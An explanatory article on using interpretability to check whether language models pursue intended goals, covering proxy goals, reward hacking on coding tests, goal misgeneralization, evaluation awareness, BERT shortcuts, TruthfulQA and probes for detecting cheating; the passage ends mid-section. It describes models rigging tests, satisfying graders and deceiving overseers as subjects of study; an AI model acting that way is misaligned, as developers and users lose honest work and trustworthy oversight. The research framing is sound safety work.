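# Interpretability of large language models as a check on whether they pursue intended goals

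## What is being checked, and where inside a language model one can look

Large language models are neural networks that developers train on large amounts of text to predict words. Interpretability is the study of what such a network computes between taking in a text and producing an answer. Researchers use it for many purposes, such as finding where a model stores facts, explaining how it does arithmetic, and checking its safety. A model can give the right answers while computing something other than the task its developers had in mind, and examining the computation might reveal this when the answers alone do not.

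### Two goals, one reward

Training usually has several stages, which *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2024) describes in a survey of more than 250 studies. In pre-training, the model predicts missing or upcoming words, and gradient descent adjusts its parameters (the learned numbers, or weights, that determine what it computes) to improve the predictions. Developers often then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Many add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, a grader scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. At every stage, the feedback is based on the model's outputs. The adjustments change the model's internals, but they strengthen whatever contributed to a good score, regardless of why it did.

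Suppose developers train a coding model on 10,000 small programming tasks. Each task has a written description and a set of automatic tests, and the model earns a reward of 1 if its program passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. The intended goal is to write programs that do what the description asks. But the model could also earn every point by working out what the tests will check and writing whatever passes them. That is a proxy goal, a different aim that gives the same behaviour as the intended goal on the training examples.

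R(x, y) is the score that the intended goal would give program y on task x, and P(x, y) is the score that the proxy would give. If R(x, y) = P(x, y) for every training task and every program the model tries, then training on R adjusts the model in exactly the same way as training on P, so we can't tell from the data which goal the finished model has. The scores differ only later, for example when a user submits a calendar task with a mistaken test that expects April to have 31 days. A model that aims to follow the description returns 30 and fails the test, while a model that aims to pass the tests returns 31.

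In real training, the intended goal often gets less reward than some alternatives. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* analyses a similar coding agent, whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model, a second network that imitates human judgement. If some training tests are wrong, a model that aims to pass only the correct ones gets less reward than it could, so training pushes against the intended goal. Getting the reward without doing the intended task is called reward hacking. The essay describes several motivations that would all produce top-scoring behaviour: seeking reward for its own sake, seeking some long-term end that requires getting through training, or a patchwork of narrow habits that happen to score well. Its sequel, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, argues that people who observe reward hacking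 in current models too rarely ask which of these motivations causes it. A capable reward-seeker has a strong incentive to find new strategies, whereas a patchwork of habits tuned to the training tasks would probably not lead a model to pursue unfamiliar strategies competently.

The problem can arise even without faulty grading. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with agents that play simple video games. In CoinRun, the agent avoids enemies and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. In a maze game, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem,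 it chose the gem 89% of the time. During training, seeking the line's colour or its shape would have earned the same reward.

Even after the CoinRun agent failed, its goal was unclear. Its behaviour fit both "move right" and "move to the tall wall at the end", and Langosco and colleagues had to run further experiments before they could favour "move right". An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can also do more damage than an incompetent one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that learned to visit spheres in the correct order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that took a wrong order, the agent followed it and got a large negative score, whereas standing still would usually have earned 0 or 1.

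### The case for looking inside

Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs. The natural black-box remedy is more varied training and testing, which can work very well. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. This worked because the experimenters already knew to vary the coin's position.

Chris Olah, a leading figure in reverse-engineering neural networks, based his case for interpretability on this limitation. He made it in *Interpretability* (Bergal and Beckstead, 2021), written for a call for research proposals by the funder Open Philanthropy. Olah argued that testing and human feedback can plausibly deal with safety problems that are easy to anticipate or observe, but that there is much less of a plan for problems nobody thought to test for. Software engineers face the same difficulty and rely on reading the code.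 A network's parameters are something like the machine instructions of a very large program, so if researchers could translate them back into understandable algorithms, auditors could review a model much as engineers review code. His extreme case was a model that behaves well during training because it has worked out that it is in training, and pursues other goals afterwards.

Olah had some evidence that inspecting a model can reveal things researchers did not anticipate. Researchers who examined CLIP, a model that relates images to text, found neurons for religion, mental health, pregnancy and other attributes that work on bias had mostly neglected, though these findings concern associations and not goals. Interpretability was still far from explaining a whole large model. The largest mechanism that anyone had reverse-engineered by then involved about 50,000 parameters, while GPT-3, the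 best-known language model of the time, has 175 billion. Some researchers have since adopted more modest aims. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda explained why his team now judges its work by measurable progress on safety problems in today's models.

Models that recognise a test pose a further difficulty for black-box methods. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the danger as deploying systems that are "right for the wrong reasons", because they show graders what the graders look for. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, is easy to read and sometimes mentions the test openly, but it can also be misleading. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied model organisms, which are models deliberately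 trained to have a known flaw so that researchers can try out methods for finding it. These models used type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often when a prompt resembled a test. The researchers resampled the main model's reasoning until no detectable mention of testing remained. A modest 7.0% gap in type-hint use between test-like and ordinary prompts persisted, and a much larger gap of 65.3% remained in a smaller replication.

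White-box methods also use the model's internals. The case for them rests on the premise that the difference between the intended goal and the proxy goal exists inside the model in a form that people can read. Whether this holds for a given model is an empirical question. Any two models that ever respond differently to the same prompt must differ somewhere internally, but a useful check needs a difference that people can recognise and that shows up before the failure, on prompts the developers already have. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) defines "internally-represented goals" broadly, to include representations that merely play the role of an explicit objective, but a patchwork of habits might not contain even those. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that several attributions of beliefs and goals may predict a system's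 behaviour equally well, with no fact of the matter about which one is correct.

### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the version that predicts the next word as the standard architecture of the GPT, Gemini and Claude models, although OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its recent models.

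A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from Chang and Bergen, "This is preposterous!" becomes "this", "is", "prepo", "ster", "ous" and "!". A model's vocabulary generally has between 30,000 and 250,000 tokens. The model stores an embedding for each one, which is a list of numbers it learned in training. It starts processing the text by looking up the embedding of every token. In GPT-3, each embedding has 12,288 numbers.

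The lists then pass through a stack of layers, 96 in GPT-3. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head multiplies each token's current list by learned matrices to obtain three shorter lists, called a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head compares that token's query with its own key and those of earlier tokens, and copies more of the value from tokens whose keys match more closely. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a text about Mr Dursley, whose name the model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". One head records that "urs" came after "D". When "Mr D" appears again, a head in a later layer uses that record to raise the score of "urs" as the next token.

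Each layer also contains a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on one token at a time. Each neuron in the MLP takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the token's list, applies a simple nonlinear function, and adds its own fixed pattern to the output, scaled by the result. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the list has numbers, which for GPT-3 would mean 49,152 in every layer.

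Heads and MLPs do not overwrite the token's list. They add to it:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + aₗ + mₗ

Here hₗ is the list, or vector, at one token as it enters layer l, aₗ is the combined output of that layer's attention heads at that token, and mₗ is the output of its MLP, which runs after the heads' output has been added. (The formula omits some rescaling steps.) Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel that every layer reads from and writes to, but that does no processing itself. At any depth it is the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) builds on the same sum and states its most important consequence for inspection, that components in different layers can communicate only through the stream. If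 an early layer detects that the April test is wrong and a later layer uses that information, the information has to travel through the stream.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix. This gives one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. To write a longer answer, the program running the model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

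A model's activations are the numbers it computes at each layer and token. Unlike the parameters, they change with every text. When GPT-3 reads its maximum input of 2,048 tokens, the residual stream alone passes through about 2.4 billion values. The individual positions in the stream's vectors need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with the matrices that read and write it, would not change the model's behaviour. Many methods therefore look for directions, which are vectors in the space of activations along which some property of the text or of the model's state varies.

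### BERT and GPT-3

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a transformer from Google that learns by filling in blanks. The training procedure picks 15% of the tokens in a text, replaces most of them with a mask marker, and has the model recover the originals. In "The ___ walked", for example, the model can use the words on both sides of the gap. The larger of BERT's two main versions has 24 layers and 340 million parameters. To apply BERT to a task such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, developers add a single output layer and fine-tune the whole model on labelled examples. Google released the code and the trained models, so anyone could record BERT's activations, and so many people did that the work became known as "BERTology".

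*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which reads only the text to the left and predicts the next token. GPT-3 has about 500 times as many parameters as the larger BERT. Users do not need to fine-tune it, because they can describe a task in the prompt, often with 10 to 100 worked examples, without changing the parameters. This changes what a check on goals has to examine. Fine-tuning data set a BERT model's task once, and the worry is that the model has learned a shortcut from those data, whereas GPT-3 has to infer a new task from each prompt.

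OpenAI never published GPT-3's weights. Outsiders could pay to use the model, but *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a family of open models for research, notes that OpenAI restricted what research they could do with it. *OPT* (2022) says such arrangements kept researchers from studying how and why large models work, and Meta built the OPT models, at sizes up to GPT-3's, partly to address this. Studies of "GPT" internals from those years therefore examined other models. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), for example, used OpenAI's GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's first new open-weight LLMs in six years are here*, OpenAI released no language model weights between GPT-2 in 2019 and its gpt-oss models. GPT-2 and GPT-3 share most of their design, so findings may well carry over, but Rai and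 colleagues treat whether the same internal structures recur across models as a question to test each time.

### What would count as evidence of a goal

None of these components is labelled "goal", and Anthropic notes that neurons rarely correspond cleanly to a concept people would recognise. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats calling a model a reward-seeker as a summary of its behaviour that helps with prediction, without claiming that the network has a part that corresponds to that motivation. The CoinRun agent shows how looking for such a part can mislead. Langosco and colleagues found that its actor, which chose the moves, and its critic, which estimated future reward, had learned different proxies. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic could have mispredicted the actor's behaviour.

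Researchers therefore have to combine different kinds of evidence. One kind concerns what a model represents. Suppose a researcher studying the coding model finds a direction in the residual stream that separates tasks with sound tests from tasks with faulty ones. The model then encodes that the April test is wrong. This is consistent with a model that aims to pass the tests, but a model that aims to follow the description might also encode the error and ignore the test. Rai and colleagues note, in discussing features (properties of the input that activations encode), that knowing what information is present does not show how the model uses it.

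Researchers can get causal evidence by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model is running and watching how the output changes. If weakening the representation of the test's expected value changes the program's answer from 31 to 30, that representation was helping to produce the 31. Anthropic researchers used a similar intervention in an audit of a model with a planted goal. Interventions give much stronger evidence than correlations, but only for the prompts tested, and a claim about a model's goal covers its behaviour across many situations.

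A model may also represent its own circumstances, such as that a grader will score the answer, that the task looks like a test, or that someone is monitoring the run. An internal estimate that a test is under way is called evaluation awareness, whether or not the model mentions it. Such representations matter in the coding example because a model that aims to satisfy a grader needs some information about what the grader checks. But any prompt that mentions tests will produce a representation of a test in a well-behaved model too. The representation is stronger evidence of that aim when nothing in the prompt refers to a grader, and stronger still when intervening on the representation changes the answer.

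Olah's 2021 proposal shows how these kinds of evidence combine in a harder case, where a model deliberately deceives its users. His weaker definition of deception requires that the model internally represent a statement as false and produce it anyway. His stronger definition also requires that the model represent another participant in the conversation and aim to persuade them of the falsehood. Testing for the weaker kind takes evidence about what the model represents, while testing for the stronger kind also takes evidence about its situation and aim. An observer who knows what a person wants can often infer what they believe from their actions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that a language model's wants and beliefs are both uncertain, and that a model that only converses takes no separate actions against which to check its words.

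## Right answers for the wrong reason in BERT and GPT-3

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers showed that BERT and GPT-3 could do well on a task without doing what its designers intended. Both models are long obsolete, but the results remain useful because the researchers could say fairly exactly what the models relied on, which gives any interpretability method something definite to find. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a "shortcut" as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as real-world use. Shortcuts resemble proxy goals, though it is debatable whether "goal" is the right word for them.

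### An argument test without the argument

The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task gives a model a claim, a reason for it and two candidate warrants. A warrant is the unstated assumption that connects a reason to a claim. In one test item, the claim is "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason is "People can choose not to use Google". The correct warrant is "Other search engines don't redirect to Google". The wrong one, "All other search engines redirect to Google", would make the same reason support the opposite claim.

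Choosing correctly seems to require knowledge of search engines and monopolies, which the item does not supply. In an earlier competition, only one system scored above 60%, where guessing gives 50%. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, fine-tuned the larger version of BERT on the task's 1,210 training examples, and the best of 20 runs scored 77%. People without training averaged 80%. The result surprised the researchers, so they looked at the items that BERT got right in run after run. Certain words in the warrants, especially "not", seemed to determine its answers.

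Niven and Kao described each cue word with two numbers. Coverage is the share of items in which the word appears in only one of the two warrants. Productivity is the share of those items in which the warrant containing the word is correct. Across the dataset, "not" had a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61%. A program that picked the warrant with "not", and guessed on the other items, would score 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5, or about 57%. On the test items alone it would score about 52%, so "not" cannot explain BERT's score by itself. Niven and Kao found weaker cues in other common words, such as "is", "do" and "are". BERT relied on "not" less than simpler models did, and had apparently learned when to ignore it and use something else.

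Niven and Kao trained BERT on the warrants alone to test how well a model could score using such cues. Without a claim or a reason there is no argument to follow, yet the best run scored 71%. Adding the reason raised the score to 75%, and adding the claim instead raised it to 73%. Niven and Kao added these two gains to the 71% and concluded that cues account for the entire 77%. The sum is only suggestive, because a model that can score 71% from cues might still work differently when it has the whole argument.

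Niven and Kao's mirrored dataset provides better evidence. It adds a copy of every item with the claim negated and the correct answer switched. When the claim becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly" and the reason stays the same, the correct warrant becomes that all other search engines redirect to Google. Each warrant is then right in one version and wrong in the other, so any rule based only on the warrants scores exactly 50%, while a model that followed the argument would do as well as before. BERT, trained on the original data and tested on the mirrored data, averaged 50%, and its best run reached 53%. Niven and Kao concluded that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That seems fair for BERT trained on these 1,210 examples, but the test doesn't show what BERT could have learned from better ones.

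### Word overlap instead of inference

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and judges whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. A common training set, MNLI, has 392,702 sentence pairs. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MNLI were largely checking whether the two sentences shared words. Models could have learned this shortcut from the training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, since "entailed" was the right answer for 2,158 of them and the wrong answer for 261.

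The researchers defined three versions of the shortcut and built a test set, HANS, to detect them. It has 30 sentence templates with 1,000 pairs for each. In half of the pairs the shortcut gives the right answer, and in the other half it gives the wrong one. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, so that a model could not succeed just by judging whether the hypothesis sounded likely. BERT scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test. Its results on HANS, where guessing gives 50%, were very different for the two halves:

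| BERT answers "entailed" if the hypothesis… | A pair for which this is wrong | Accuracy where the shortcut is right | Accuracy where the shortcut is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the premise | "The doctor saw the lawyer" / "The lawyer saw the doctor" | 95% | 16% |
| is an unbroken run of words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
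| is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

Crowdworkers also found HANS fairly hard, averaging 76% accuracy. They did about equally well on both halves of the dataset, while BERT's errors were almost all in one direction.

When the hypothesis swapped the subject and object of the premise, as in the doctor and lawyer example, BERT scored 0%. Earlier work had found that BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. So McCoy and colleagues thought that BERT probably had the grammatical information it needed, but that training on MNLI had not taught it how to use that information for inference. Their test could not confirm this because it measured only BERT's answers. Researchers later used interchange interventions, which copy activations from one run of BERT into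 another, to test what its inferences depend on.

Retraining BERT removed one shortcut but probably taught it another. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs (about 8% of MNLI's size) to the training data, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100%. When they left some sentence types out of the added data, the results were mixed. Before retraining, BERT had always recognized that a passive premise, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists", entailed its active counterpart. With those pairs left out, its accuracy on them fell to 0%. The added data still included passive premises that did not entail the hypothesis, so BERT had probably learned to answer "not entailed" whenever it read a passive premise.

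### GPT-3 and popular misconceptions

GPT-3 was not fine-tuned on a labelled dataset, so it had less opportunity to pick up cues of this kind. But it had learned to imitate text, much of it from the web. For most factual questions, what people typically write is true, so a model that imitates them will answer correctly. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) looked for questions that a model would get wrong by imitating what people typically write.

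They wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories, that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. They tried out a first batch on the largest GPT-3 and dropped the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without this filter. Lin and colleagues judged whether each answer was true, and separately whether it was informative, because "I have no comment" counts as a truthful answer. These were the results for GPT-3 at four sizes:

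| Parameters | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model explained what a mirror is, and the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Larger models gave fewer true answers, partly because small models often avoided falsehoods by giving unhelpful answers. The share of answers that were both true and informative hardly changed above the smallest size. The question filter also put the largest model at a disadvantage. On the 380 unfiltered questions, the average truth score (on a scale of 0 to 1) fell from 0.38 for the smallest model to 0.26 for the 6.7-billion-parameter model, then rose slightly to 0.28 for the largest.

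Lin and colleagues call a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if the training text makes it likely. They contrast this with an arithmetic error in which GPT-3 gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123, instead of 152,643. A model that learns the training text better should make fewer arithmetic errors but produce more imitative falsehoods. To test whether odd phrasing was the real cause, they changed one to three words in each question, making it ordinary trivia with the same form. Larger models answered these questions more truthfully. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference, and a separate family of models that had not been used to filter the questions also became less truthful with size. This is good evidence that GPT-3 was continuing typical web text, although Lin and colleagues accept that a subtler weakness related to the questions' meaning is harder to rule out.

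### Are these failures of goals?

One could object that neither model had a goal that could be wrong. BERT learned to map sentences to labels from data that rarely penalised its shortcuts, and GPT-3 did what its training rewarded. Chang and Bergen similarly describe many weaknesses of language models as patterns in text that the models generalise too far or not far enough. On this view, the models needed better data or more ability.

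The experiments give no sign that BERT or GPT-3 represented an aim, or would have found new ways to achieve one. Answering "entailed" whenever the words overlap requires no aim. Talk of goals fits the agents that hacked their rewards in 2026 much better. But a lack of ability does not fully explain the failures, since BERT could apparently tell subjects from objects but did not use the distinction. The evidence on GPT-3 is less clear. A prompt that encouraged truthfulness raised the largest model's share of true answers from 20% to 58%, against 94% for a person, but the share that were both true and informative rose only from 18% to 21%. Much of the gain came from answers that asserted less. Lin and colleagues noted that interpretability methods could not yet systematically determine whether a model "knows" an answer it does not give.

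In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) later distinguished between the background knowledge the test depends on and the "truthful orientation" it also depends on, which training can strengthen. Likewise, a check on BERT's internals would have had to show that the answer depended on word overlap, not just find the relevant grammatical knowledge.

### Someone had to guess the shortcut

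Researchers made all of these discoveries by testing the models' behavior, without examining their internals. Niven and Kao noticed the cue words and designed a dataset that made them useless. McCoy and colleagues started with a hypothesis about word overlap, and Lin and colleagues with one about imitation. A test built this way can be decisive about the shortcut it targets, but a model with a different shortcut might pass. Any model that relies on word overlap, for example, will fail half of HANS.

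TruthfulQA shows how easily people miss a shortcut. Many researchers used a multiple-choice version of the test, in which several of the wrong options were often paraphrases of each other. Alex Turner's *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that simple rules, such as picking the odd one out, could in theory score 79.6% on it without access to the questions. Evans and colleagues responded with a version that has one true and one false answer per question, similar in form and length where possible. Nearly all models did better on the new version, which suggests that they had not been exploiting the extra options.

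The new version also had a shortcut. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) found that 25% of the true answers in it open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. Using only this and five other surface features, without seeing the questions, a simple classifier could tell true answers from false with 68.9% accuracy. Removing 314 of the 790 answer pairs lowered its accuracy to 52.2%. The ranking of 14 open models changed little, so the shortcut had probably not determined which models did best. The cleaned test may still contain cues that those six features don't capture.

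Researchers have started to automate the work of guessing which shortcuts a model uses. In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that checks whether a text has the pattern. Statistical tests then select the patterns associated with a particular label. For example, "never" is associated with contradiction in MNLI, but this doesn't show that a model trained on MNLI uses the word. So another language model edits the pattern out of a text while preserving the relationship between the sentences, and the researchers measure how much the classifier's prediction changes. The method rediscovered the word-overlap and negation shortcuts and confirmed that BERT used nine of ten candidate patterns. This automates much of the work people did in 2019, but it can find only patterns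 that the first model proposes and that a short program can recognise in the text, so it could miss an aim such as satisfying a grader, which may not leave any such pattern.

### What later models do on these tests

The decline in truthfulness with size did not last. Evans and colleagues reported in 2025 that the most capable models were often the most truthful on TruthfulQA, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human level on the two-option version. They credit part of the improvement to later training stages that target truthfulness. In *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025), even a DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters answered 70% of the open-ended questions truthfully and 63% informatively, though a language model graded the answers.

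Shortcuts in inference have proved more persistent. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted every noun from MNLI's sentence pairs, which leaves many of them difficult or impossible for people to judge. Seven recent language models, answering without reasoning first, kept 36% to 70% of their above-chance accuracy. On ANLI, a similar dataset whose writers had tried to fool strong models, the same models kept only 14% to 29%. An eighth model, Grok 4.7, reasoned before answering and kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, but the researchers tested it on only 400 items per task.

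The models might have memorised MNLI, which is old and widely available. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, some in MNLI's style and others without its best-known cues. With the nouns deleted, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style items than on the others, so they could exploit the cues in sentences they had never seen. With the sentences intact, the models got 93% to 98% of the items without those cues right, so they could also draw the inference properly. On an ordinary MNLI item, exploiting the cues and drawing the inference lead to the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't show which the model did.

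## Probes trained on a model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text, or of the model's state, from the model's activations. It might show whether a model that labelled an MNLI item correctly drew the inference or relied on superficial cues. A probe also adds very little computation, because the model already computes its activations, whereas having a second language model read everything the first one writes can double the computation.

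### Fitting a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to detect when the coding model described earlier is cheating. She collects transcripts in which the model rigs the tests, which she labels 1, and honest transcripts, which she labels 0. She runs each transcript through the model and saves one activation vector, usually the residual stream at a chosen layer and token. She sets aside some of these labelled vectors for testing.

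The simplest probe uses only the average of each class. If μ₁ is the mean of the cheating activations and μ₀ the mean of the honest ones, the probe's direction and its score for a new activation h are:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

s(h) = w · (h − m), where m = (μ₁ + μ₀) / 2

The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. A positive score means h is closer to the cheating mean than to the honest one.

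The other common choice is logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability:

p(h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training adjusts w and b to minimise the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] over the labelled examples, where y is the label. This loss is large when the probe assigns a high probability to the wrong label. Logistic regression usually fits the training examples better than the difference of means does, but it can do so by relying on accidental differences between the two classes.

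The researcher then runs the probe on the examples she put aside, and preferably on examples from a different setting too. Many studies report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

An invented model with only two numbers in each activation shows how a probe can go wrong. The first number is high when the text is about cheating, and the second is high when the model is itself rigging the tests. In the training transcripts, the model talks about what it is doing whenever it cheats, so the cheating activations average (5, 2). The honest transcripts are ordinary coding and average (1, 0). The difference of means is (4, 2) and the midpoint is (3, 1), so the score is 4 × (first number − 3) + 2 × (second number − 1). The "first probe" column below gives the results:

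| Text | Activation | First probe | Second probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model rigs the tests and discusses it | (5, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| The model writes ordinary honest code | (1, 0) | −10 | −2 |
| The model summarises a news article about exam fraud | (5, 0) | 6 | −2 |
| The model rigs the tests without comment | (1, 2) | −6 | 2 |

The first probe separates its training classes perfectly, yet it flags the news summary and misses the silent cheating. For the second probe, the researcher replaces the ordinary code with honest texts about cheating, which average (5, 0). The difference of means becomes (0, 2), and the probe classifies all four cases correctly. So what a probe detects depends on how its two classes of training examples differ. Real activations have thousands of unlabelled numbers, so nobody can see at a glance which property a probe detects.

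### Grammar in BERT's layers

Many of the first probes of transformers looked for grammar, because linguists had already labelled large amounts of text. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) used eight labelling tasks in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, such as identifying a word's part of speech or deciding whether two phrases refer to the same person. They kept BERT's weights fixed so that the model could not adapt to the tasks. Each probe received only the vectors for the words it had to label, so any information it had about the rest of the sentence came from BERT.

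To find where the information appeared, they trained a series of probes for each task. The first could use only BERT's initial embeddings, the next could also use layer 1, and so on up to layer 24. The gain Δₗ is the improvement in score from adding layer l, and the average layer at which BERT "resolves" the task is Σ l·Δₗ / Σ Δₗ. For example, if a task's score rose only at layers 2 and 6, by 10 points each, the average would be layer 4.

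The tasks appeared across the layers in the order in which older language software had handled them, with parts of speech first, followed by phrases, grammatical relations, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference. Individual sentences could depart from this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first classified "toronto" as a place, then as an organisation (the sports team) after identifying it as the thing being smoked. Many examples needed only the first few layers, which Tenney and colleagues put down to shallow statistical shortcuts. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found roughly the same order in a Dutch and a multilingual BERT, but with part-of-speech information spread over more layers than the peak in accuracy suggested.

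Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether BERT encoded whole syntax trees. In a syntax tree, lines connect each word to the words it depends on. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "store" stands next to "was", but the two are four steps apart in the tree, while "chef" and "was" are one step apart. The probe is a matrix B that defines a distance between the vectors of words i and j:

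d(i, j)² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Hewitt and Manning trained B on sentences with known trees to make this squared distance as close as possible to the number of steps between the words in the tree. On new sentences, they linked the words into the tree with the shortest total distance and counted how many links were correct. With activations from layer 15 of the larger BERT, 82.5% of the links were correct, compared with 48.9% when each word was linked to the next. The best baseline, which passed word embeddings through an untrained network, reached 59.8%. This baseline matters because it had as much capacity as a trained model but had learned nothing about syntax. The probe needed only 64 to 128 of the 1,024 available dimensions. Linguistic studies still use this probe. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) fits one at each point of the residual stream and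 measures how well it recovers each of 42 types of grammatical relation.

The structural probe suggests that BERT usually encodes the link between a verb and its subject even before fine-tuning. This fits McCoy and colleagues' explanation that BERT failed on HANS because it did not use the grammatical information it had. In *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the method, Hewitt accepted that a probe can show only that a model encodes a phenomenon in a form the probe can extract, not that the model has learned it.

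### Has the probe learned the task itself?

Some of a probe's accuracy may come from its own training. For instance, a part-of-speech probe could learn to map each word's activations to the tag that word usually had in the training data. It would score well on any activations that identify the word, even if the model did not represent parts of speech.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 that the real task used, and applied it wherever the word appeared. "Cat" might always get the tag for adverbs. The model has no reason to encode these tags, so a probe can learn them only by memorising. Then:

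selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested this on ELMo, a language model from just before BERT. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and scored 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units was about as accurate on the real task, at 97.3%, but scored 92.8% on the control task. Its selectivity was only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy gives little information about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by only a tenth of a point. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, did not reliably improve selectivity.

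Selectivity can also reverse a conclusion about where a model stores information. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because words are easier to identify there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble natural language, because it gives "love" a single tag although the word can be a noun or a verb. The best solution to the control task is pure memorisation, so the score may be a poor measure of what a probe could learn about a task in which context matters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, still presents selectivity as a standard baseline.

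Researchers now design controls for the specific shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which states from a model's chain of thought would lead to success when copied into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting a state's position in the chain. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average AUROC of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Researchers could create a similar control for a probe that detects cheating by shuffling its labels among transcripts that discuss cheating equally often.

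### Encoded or used

Even a selective probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information it detects. A model might encode a property because it helps with some other task, or because it is closely related to something else the model needs. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT used a property by deleting that information and checking whether the model's behaviour changed.

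They first trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech. They then removed the probe's direction from every activation. For a single direction w of length 1, the edited activation is:

h′ = h − (w · h)w

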